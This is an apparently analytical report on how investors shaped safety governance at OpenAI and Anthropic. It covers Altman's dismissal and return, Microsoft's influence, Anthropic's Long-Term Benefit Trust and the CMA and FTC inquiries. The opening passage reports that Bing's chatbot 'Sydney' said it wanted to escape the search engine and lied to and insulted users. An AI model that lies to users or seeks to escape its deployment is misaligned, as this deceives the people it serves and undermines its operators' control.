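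Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, soon published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. Mollman (2023) reported that the two-hour exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". Other users received insults and lies, according to Business Today (2023). Microsoft quickly limited the chatbot's responses and then needed several months to make long conversations reasonably stable again.

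Microsoft's defence, given in its summit paper, is that it tested the model with OpenAI, put the search product through many further rounds of testing, and began with a limited preview so that it could fix problems before a wider release. The known harm from the launch was mostly embarrassment. The Decoder criticised the launch but also gave the opposing view that AI models can only benefit society if people develop them in contact with it.

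Embarrassment made Microsoft act, which gives some support to the idea that a partner whose name is on a product will look after its safety. But Microsoft acted after the launch, and OpenAI, which had built the model, could apparently only advise against launching. If the model had been able to help someone attack a power grid, limiting conversations a week or two later might have been too late. Semafor also quotes Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant, who called it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make great financial sacrifices that the law doesn't require.

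### Why the directors dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors could stop a launch only if they knew about it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Another, Tasha McCauley, testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. According to GeekWire, Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he probably had not emailed them about this release.

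If Hagey's account is right, Altman also gave the directors wrong information about what the joint safety board had approved. In the winter of 2022 he told them it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned it had approved only one.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described something similar under oath. She testified that Altman was not truthful about whether a new model needed the joint board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman of releasing without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put the accusation to David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, who answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

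On 17 November 2023, the directors announced that they had fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not publicly accuse him of releasing a dangerous model.

Safety also comes up in later testimony, but mostly as one complaint among several. Luciano-Adams reports that former directors cited concerns about safety protocols alongside a "consistent pattern of lying". In her deposition, McCauley mentioned resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that OpenAI's senior leaders had raised. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, a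 grievance that had little to do with safety. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

Altman's alleged lack of candour was partly about safety reviews, though it would be wrong to describe his dismissal as an attempt to stop a particular model. The nonprofit's directors relied on him to tell them what the joint board had approved. If his reports were unreliable, they could not properly use their power over releases, however strong their formal authority was.

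### Five days in November

The directors did not need Microsoft's permission to fire Sam Altman (Confino, 2023). Microsoft had no board seat and, in the words of its executive Michael Wetter, "zero voting rights". It did have a consent right. According to GeekWire, OpenAI's 2019 partnership agreement required the partners who had contributed most of the money to approve "Major Decisions", and Microsoft had contributed 85%. These decisions included mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure, but apparently not the choice of chief executive.

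The directors voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that evening that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The directors also removed Greg Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, as did OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would leave too.

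Early on Saturday, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. ("responsible artificial intelligence") and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed", and Altman acknowledged the message.

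On Sunday, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft had calculated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the shares they had not yet earned would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice its $13 billion investment in the company.

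Those shares gave employees a strong financial interest in the outcome. According to press reports at the time, OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees could expect to lose a great deal if OpenAI collapsed, but much less if Microsoft hired them on the terms in its cost estimate.

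By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors reinstated Altman, and eventually nearly everyone signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Murati testified that she had backed Altman's return because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. According to a trial report on the website SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less devoted to AI safety. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that staff wanted faster releases, or even that they trusted Altman.

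The directors had meanwhile told the staff very little. At one meeting, Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors were still reluctant to explain it.

### Choosing the new directors

While negotiating his return on Tuesday 21 November, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask what they thought of possible directors. Musk's lawyers obtained the messages, and GeekWire published many of the candidates' names after Nadella testified in May 2026.

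| Candidate | Background | Microsoft's response | Joined the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | "Strong strong no" from Scott; Nadella also objected | No |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | "Great", according to Scott | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Yes, in March 2024 |
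| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | "Too risky", according to Smith | Yes, in November 2023 |

Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. His concern is understandable, since Microsoft was sharing its plans with OpenAI, but it was about Microsoft's business. Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, might have been well placed to tell OpenAI when it depended too much on Microsoft.

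Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Altman proposed a board of Summers, the software executive Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. Smith called Summers "so mercurial", Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", and Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. Summers and Taylor joined the board, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Taylor added that the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors. Even so, Altman was asking an investor to approve the people who would supervise him, a choice that neither he nor Microsoft was supposed to control.

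Molo asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella replied, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." He had wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from "blow[ing] up", and had proposed mostly business leaders. His view was reasonable given how little the old board had told him. But a board also needs to understand its safety staff's reports, and Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. OpenAI later added to its board Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs its safety committee.

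Microsoft also got a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which gave it a formal way to avoid another surprise. OpenAI announced the seat on 29 November, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status* reported. Microsoft had pushed for it after the dismissal but gave it up in July 2024, saying that it had seen "significant progress" and no longer needed the seat, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

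### Whether Microsoft forced the directors to give way

Toner thinks Microsoft changed the result. She testified that its offer to hire every OpenAI employee "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and so gave Altman more leverage. Before the offer, the directors could hope that many employees would stay rather than give up valuable shares and look for another job. Afterwards, they had to expect OpenAI, which they had dismissed Altman to protect, to lose nearly all its staff.

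McCauley recalled a conversation in which Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", and said the directors had thought this was the wrong move. Nadella denies ever demanding Altman's return, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Both accounts could be true, because a large investor can make its preference clear without demanding anything.

By his own account, Nadella steadied a company whose board had lost control of it. He told the court that he had asked the directors for a specific explanation and never got one, and he called their conduct "amateur city". He also said he wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and keep OpenAI's people from going to Google or Musk's company xAI (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

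Employees had begun threatening to leave before Nadella's public announcement, and other AI companies would have hired many of them. OpenAI's staff dispersing would not obviously have improved safety, because its researchers would have continued similar work for companies that had no nonprofit board. Microsoft's customers had also built services on OpenAI's models, and could fairly expect to know whether those services would still work the following week.

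But Microsoft could have steadied OpenAI without taking Altman's side as completely as it did. It could have promised to keep OpenAI's services running and given Shear a few weeks to investigate before offering to hire people. Nadella had a reason not to wait, since he thought the "worst outcome" was for the staff to join Microsoft's competitors. I think Microsoft made Altman's victory much more likely, though it started neither the dispute nor the staff revolt. The directors' silence probably mattered as much, because employees had a clear offer from Microsoft and heard almost no argument for turning it down.

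### The court's decision

Elon Musk's lawsuit claimed, among other things, that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late, GeekWire reports. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

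Microsoft's lawyer based his closing argument on a September 2020 tweet in which Musk called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". The lawyer argued that if Musk believed this in 2020, he had missed the three-year deadline by the time he sued in 2024. This defence did not require Microsoft to show that Musk's complaint about its influence was false. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding.

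The verdict therefore does not prove that Microsoft respected OpenAI's governance. Even a ruling on the merits would have left much of the safety question open, because Microsoft could have met all its legal duties and still made it harder for OpenAI's directors to stop a dangerous model.

### What Microsoft could have done without OpenAI

OpenAI's charter allowed the directors to halt its work on AGI. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that less than two months before the dismissal, an interviewer asked Toner on stage whether she would really do it, and she avoided the question. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so a halt would also have left open what Microsoft would do next.

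After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft would be fine if OpenAI disappeared the next day: "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He added, "We are below them, above them, around them." He later testified that he had been trying to show customers they could count on Microsoft, The American Bazaar reports. That explanation is plausible, but the remark is still relevant to safety, because customers want the service to continue whatever happens at OpenAI, while a safety halt works only if the service can be stopped.

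Suppose that releasing a model creates a 10% chance of a serious accident. If only the developer has the model, its directors can remove that risk by halting the release. Now suppose that a licensee also has a copy, that there is an 80% chance it would release the model despite the halt, and that its release would be just as risky. Halting would then reduce the risk only from 10% to 8% (0.8 × 10%), while the developer would still lose all the revenue from its own launch. The licence therefore gives the directors less reason to order a halt.

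The licensee may be more or less careful than the developer. If the developer halts a release, the licensee goes ahead with probability *p*, and its release is *r* times as dangerous as the developer's, then the halt achieves a fraction 1 − *pr* of the intended reduction in risk. If *p* is 0.8 and the licensee's better safeguards halve the danger, the fraction is 0.6. With the same *p*, it falls to zero at *r* = 1.25. Above that, halting makes an accident more likely, because the directors have left the release to a less careful company. The Bing launch is a reason to take that case seriously, although one bad launch is not enough to estimate *r* for Microsoft.

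In November 2023, *p* was probably high for models that OpenAI had already finished. Microsoft owned the data centres and sold products built on the models. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times, a few Microsoft teams also had access to the code and the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy. Microsoft would have needed people to maintain the models, but it could probably have kept Bing and Copilot running without OpenAI's staff for quite a while.

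Microsoft still depended on OpenAI to develop the next model. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. The 2023 agreement let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI, about a tenth of the engineers there. They would have known something about how OpenAI trained its models, but they could hardly have replaced the rest. The $25 billion Microsoft was considering spending on OpenAI's staff also suggests that Microsoft did not think the licence was enough, though part of that price was for keeping the staff away from competitors.

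If Microsoft had a 20% chance of building the next model without OpenAI's staff, a halt at OpenAI would still have been 80% as effective, at least until Microsoft had hired and trained a new team. Nadella's claim to have "all the capability" was therefore much too strong for future models, unless he was counting on hiring OpenAI's staff.

Microsoft was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers, and its licence to OpenAI's code and models made its offer better than any competitor's. Researchers who went to Google would have had to leave that code and those models behind. At Microsoft they might have picked up much of their old work, on computers that Microsoft already owned. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him, or anyone who followed him to Microsoft, away from the models. They therefore lacked the power to exclude others, which Hart and Moore treat as ownership.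 If the staff had joined Microsoft, its chance of building the next model might have gone back up to 0.8, and a halt would again have achieved only a fifth of its purpose.

The directors never tried a halt, so its effect is partly guesswork. If they had shown employees a failed safety test, those who revolted over an unexplained dismissal might have accepted a delay, and Campbell and others like her might have refused to continue the work at Microsoft. The companies have since rewritten the licence, but in 2023 the effect of a halt would have depended heavily on how many of OpenAI's staff agreed with it.

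## Anthropic's non-voting investors and the competition inquiries, 2021–2025

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, it needed billions of dollars from companies that own data centres, but it gave Amazon and Google no votes or board seats. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to elect most of its directors. An investor that disliked a safety decision could complain or refuse to invest again, but it could not vote the directors out. Critics doubted the trust was as independent as it looked, and competition regulators in the United States and the UK asked how much influence an investor can have without votes.

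### What Amazon and Google got for their money

Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic came in three parts, and Google had invested $2.55 billion by January 2025, according to public reports collected by the FTC. Silicon Republic reports how Google's larger investment was split.

| Date | Investor | Amount | Main terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Google | $550 million | A side letter on Google's rights, first signed in October 2022 |
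| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | Anthropic spends $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, uses Amazon's chips and sells its models on Amazon's cloud |
| October 2023 | Google | $500 million at once, $1.5 billion over time | Anthropic spends at least $3 billion on Google's cloud |
| March 2024 | Amazon | $2.75 billion | Second part of the investment begun in September 2023 |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | Amazon becomes Anthropic's "primary training partner" |

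Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic consisted of two notes that could convert into non-voting shares, according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google bought non-voting shares and also lent money through notes that could convert only into more of them, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Mobile World Live put Google's stake at 10% when the CMA closed its inquiry in November 2024, and the stake later rose to about 14%.

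By March 2024, Anthropic's known commitments to spend money with the two investors totaled $7 billion, slightly more than the $6.55 billion they had invested or agreed to invest. Anthropic would have needed the computing power anyway, and supplying it costs the cloud companies money, so they were not simply getting their investment back.

Anthropic kept some freedoms that OpenAI had given up. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google on computing and distribution were non-exclusive, as was Amazon's right to use Anthropic's models in its own services.

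Amazon and Google could both consult Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. Amazon also had a right to hear first about any possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. That right appears in the CMA's summary of its Amazon decision, but the full text published later has a deletion at the same point. None of these published rights would let Amazon or Google veto a decision to delay a model.

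### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust into its first investment documents in 2021 and announced the finished design in 2023. The trust holds Class T shares, which have almost no financial value but let it elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would at first elect one of the five directors, then two, and eventually three. Investors who bought voting shares in Series C, the company's third main funding round, or later would elect one director.

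Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND research institute, and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research nonprofit. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but must first consult the directors and the chief executive. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, but it can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer data.

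Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because only shareholders could elect, remove or sue the directors. The trust would make a majority of the directors answer to its trustees as well. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure, for example, that its leaders carefully evaluated future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions.

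The trustees cannot stop a launch themselves. If Alder, the imaginary developer with the dangerous model, had such a trust, its trustees could replace directors who ignored the failed safety test, but perhaps not in the week before launch. The trustees would have to influence the launch decision mainly in advance, by choosing directors who would take the test seriously.

The trust gained power over the board in steps. The last step, which gave it a majority, was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier, according to a passage of the company's certificate of incorporation that a reader posted under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 blog post. The trust gained its majority in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024. Amazon invested $2.75 billion that month,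 which probably helped the trust gain its majority about two and a half years early. Shareholders therefore lost control of the board as the company succeeded in raising money, whereas in the venture capital contracts that fit Aghion and Bolton's theory, investors often gain control when a company does badly.

### Could shareholders disempower the trust?

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and gave shareholders a way to end it. A large enough supermajority could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors described this as a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions.

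*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises AI companies, objected that outsiders could not judge this failsafe. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority required, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid provoking shareholders who could take away their powers. The post argued that Anthropic could easily publish the figures, and that its failure to do so suggested they would look bad.

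One reader objected that an institution with limited powers is not powerless, and that the word would fit only if investors could override the trust easily, for instance by a simple majority. Another suggested that Anthropic might be hiding the trust's strength from investors, who were nervous because OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive. The first objection is fair about the word "powerless", but it doesn't answer the point about threats, since OpenAI's directors also had the formal power they needed in 2023.

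AI Lab Watch then obtained the certificate of incorporation, the company's basic legal document, from the state of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two ways shareholders can approve a change to the trust's position. One requires three groups to approve it separately: the founders, the Series A investors who bought shares in 2021, and the holders of other preferred stock (the kind investors usually buy). The other is a single vote of all voting shares.

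| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting shares | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A shares | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred shares | Majority | 75% |
| Or a single vote of all voting shares | 75% | 85% |

Neither the trust's own shares nor non-voting preferred shares count towards these thresholds. This largely resolves the worry about Amazon and Google, because as long as they hold only non-voting stock, they cannot vote against the trust, however large their stakes become.

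The founders matter much more. Suppose they hold 40% of the votes, Series A investors 10% and later investors 50%. The investors together have 60%, too little for the single vote, and the separate votes require the founders' agreement. In general, founders who voted together could block any change if they held more than 25% of the votes before November 2025, or more than 15% afterwards. So the certificate protects the trust fairly well against outside investors acting alone, but less well if the founders and the investors both want a change. In this example, holders of just over 50% of the votes could have approved a change before November 2025 if they had a majority in each group. Afterwards they would have needed at least 72.5%.

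Such a change to the certificate also needs the approval of at least 75% of the board, or four of five directors. If the trust has elected three of the five, at least two of those three must agree. But this protection depends on the trust filling its seats. When it had elected only one director, the other four could have approved a change without that director.

AI Lab Watch's author still could not see the Trust Agreement, a separate contract that also governs the trustees' powers. It lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust. He first suspected that this gave them an easy way to subvert it. A reader suggested a more innocent explanation, which was that the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees break its rules, but this trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so somebody else needs that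 right. In a later comment, the author wrote that an independent person had told him much the same, and that he now tentatively thought the voting thresholds "super reasonable". He still asked Anthropic to publish the agreement or let an outsider read it.

The trust was slow to use its powers. It was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. By June the trust had replaced neither, although it would gain the right to elect a second director in July and a third in November. The trust kept recruiting, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

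Delays in appointing trustees and electing directors are a safety problem because they leave fewer trustees to choose directors and fewer directors to ask about failed tests. There is no sign that Amazon or Google caused the delay. It may simply take time to find suitable people who have no financial interest in Anthropic.

### Influence through information and supply

The FTC's staff report of January 2025 is the fullest public account of what the three cloud companies could do besides vote. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff found that companies used such rights to different degrees, and noted that the partnerships left open the possibility of a full takeover, which some of the companies had discussed internally.

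An investor's share of revenue could extend beyond sales on its own cloud. According to press reports that the FTC cites, the partnerships also gave investors a share of what developers earned by selling access to their models directly. Internal documents confirmed that multiple partnerships involved revenue sharing, but the FTC redacted the details. An investor with a share of direct sales loses income when a developer delays a model for safety, even if the developer had planned to release it only on the developer's own service.

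The cloud companies also learned about their partners' businesses. One tracked its partner's weekly revenue and number of customers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Another cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what computers AI developers would need. Some partners exchanged engineers, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

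This information could help an investor press for an earlier release. The investor would quickly see what a delay was costing, and advance notice would let it object before the developer made a final decision. Engineers working inside a developer might also notice that a safety test had failed. The FTC does not say whether any of this happened.

The cloud companies' own chips add to the risk of hold-up. Customers can use Amazon's and Google's AI chips only in those companies' clouds, so a developer that leaves either cloud may also have to switch chips and rewrite software. OpenAI was apparently still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so in 2019. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in". But the staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law, and said they would also need evidence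 from other companies to judge the effect on competition.

### The UK's test of material influence

The CMA had to answer the narrower legal question of whether any of the partnerships amounted to a merger it could review. UK law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, including its strategic direction and commercial objectives. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest.

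An investor can have material influence without voting shares. For example, it may have a board seat, or the company may depend so heavily on its loans or computing power that a threat to withdraw them would change the company's plans. Even then, the CMA can review a partnership only if the company's UK turnover exceeds a threshold, which was £70 million at the time, or if the two partners together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

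| Partnership | Decision | Finding on influence | Why the CMA closed the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Undecided | Anthropic's UK turnover and the partners' combined share of supply were too small |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Without influence there was no merger to review |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | A "high level" of material influence | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control |

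The CMA's Google decision is the best evidence that Anthropic's approach worked. Google had no votes or board representation, and none of its agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting. Other investors held the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. The CMA reviewed many internal documents and found frequent contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters, but no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

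But Amazon had invested about three times as much by the end of 2024, and the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA said that consultation rights and agreements on computing and distribution could contribute to such influence in some circumstances. It closed the case because Anthropic was still small in the UK. Two months later, Amazon invested another $4 billion and Anthropic agreed to train its future models on Amazon's chips.

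OpenAI's case shows that an investor can influence a developer even with limited voting rights. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, Microsoft could have appointed a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed the right. Its influence came largely from its investment, its supply of computing power and its rights to OpenAI's technology.

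The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 because Microsoft might have helped to bring Altman back. By then it was too late to act on the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, so the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to determining it. The CMA took 15 months to decide. During that time, in January 2025, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, and the CMA cited OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft as an important reason for finding no de facto control.

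OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024 it sent a new submission about Microsoft's position in "five critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used its potential levers. OpenAI was seeking looser terms on computing power around then, which gave it a reason to stress its dependence on Microsoft. Earlier, it had a reason to play down that dependence, because a finding of control could have led to a full merger investigation.

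Some critics distrusted the outcome. The CMA formally launched its merger inquiry only a day before closing it, and Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA's published reasoning does not depend on such pressure, because UK law distinguishes strong influence from control. The CMA also said that closing the case did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

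### Why competition inquiries say little about safety

US and European regulators examined whether the partnerships could harm competition, for instance by denying rivals access to computing power or to the best models. Some of what they collected was also relevant to safety. The FTC ordered the companies to hand over documents about how they influenced decisions to launch, develop or discontinue products. These documents might show an investor arguing about a release date, but the FTC did not ask about safety tests or about models that a developer had held back.

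Competition and safety goals can also conflict. The CMA counted it as a benefit that partnerships help developers to "bring their models to market faster and on a broader basis". If Birch persuaded Alder to release its dangerous model three months early on every cloud, customers would have more choice, and a competition regulator might see nothing wrong. The regulator might be more suspicious if Birch persuaded Alder to wait, since Birch also sells its own models.

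The CMA's reasoning about Google is less reassuring for the same reason. Amazon and Google compete, so each may resist the other's attempts to steer Anthropic's business. But both sell Anthropic's models on their clouds and profit if Anthropic grows. They might disagree about whose chips Anthropic should use but agree that it should release a new model soon. Anthropic's managers might want an early release too, in which case nobody would need to apply pressure and the internal documents would show no disagreement about the timing.

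The published reports and decisions describe no case in which a developer wanted to delay a model for safety reasons and an investor objected. OpenAI's examples of how Microsoft used its influence might include one, but the CMA did not publish them.

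## How investors' conditions shaped OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

In October 2024 and spring 2025, investors offered OpenAI large sums on terms that would worsen if it kept its capped-profit structure. OpenAI gave up the cap a year after the first deal. It also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected.

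### The conditions attached to the money

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, in a round led by Thrive Capital that valued it at $157 billion. The New York Times reported, from documents it had reviewed, that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. This put the investors in much the same position as holders of a convertible note. Reuters had reported during the negotiations that the valuation also depended on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' returns.

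SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, made part of its own investment in OpenAI depend on the restructuring. It announced on 1 April 2025 that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion, and planned to pass $10 billion of that to other investors. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and $30 billion around the end of the year, but the second payment could shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025.

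| Investment | Full amount | Deadline | If OpenAI did not restructure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round | $6.6 billion | Two years, so October 2026 | The money becomes debt | The New York Times, from documents |
| SoftBank's 2025 round | $40 billion | 31 December 2025 | The total falls to as little as $20 billion | SoftBank's announcement |

OpenAI thus stood to owe $6.6 billion and to miss out on another $20 billion. Together that is about twice its 2025 revenue.

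As reported, neither condition mentioned safety or included a vote for investors. Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on their value, and they did not need to care who could halt a release. But OpenAI had written the cap into the same agreements as its duty to put its mission first, so removing the cap also meant reopening the terms of that duty.

### From the December plan to the October deal

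OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. To explain the change, OpenAI wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at this scale. The campaign Not For Private Gain later pointed out that the plan gave the nonprofit no explicit role in AI safety or security.

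The plan could proceed only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not block it. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, and both offices supervise such assets. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported in January that California had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity. In April, a group of nonprofits, unions and foundations petitioned the state to act, arguing that OpenAI had already let charitable assets be diverted to private profit (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

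On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, a decision it credited to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap. Sam Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but that OpenAI was now moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

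Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Negotiations continued until late October. Delaware then formally stated that it did not object to the restructuring, more than a year after starting its review (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California signed an agreement with OpenAI. The for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit that oversees it became the OpenAI Foundation.

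SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025 even though the nonprofit had kept its power over the company's directors, so SoftBank's condition did not require OpenAI to end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, OpenAI may have proposed a bigger change than its investors insisted on, perhaps because its managers also preferred a simpler structure, or because it expected later investors to ask for more. The investors' conditions do explain why OpenAI had to restructure in some way before the end of 2025.

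### Why Microsoft had to agree

Microsoft could block the restructuring because its consent right covered changes to the company's structure. It also held capped interests that OpenAI needed to exchange for shares. The exchange required a decision about how many shares those interests were worth, and no formula in the public record determines that number.

SoftBank's deadline gave Microsoft more bargaining power and put it in roughly the position of the skipper in Hart and Moore's example. OpenAI could not collect the full $40 billion until Microsoft agreed to the restructuring, and it had more to lose from waiting past December than Microsoft did. Microsoft also had a reason to settle, since a failed restructuring would have reduced the value of its investment. The two companies announced a preliminary understanding in September and a final agreement on 28 October.

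Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI Group, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The companies valued the stake at about $135 billion, roughly ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested under its three capped deals. They rewrote Microsoft's licence and revenue terms in the same agreement.

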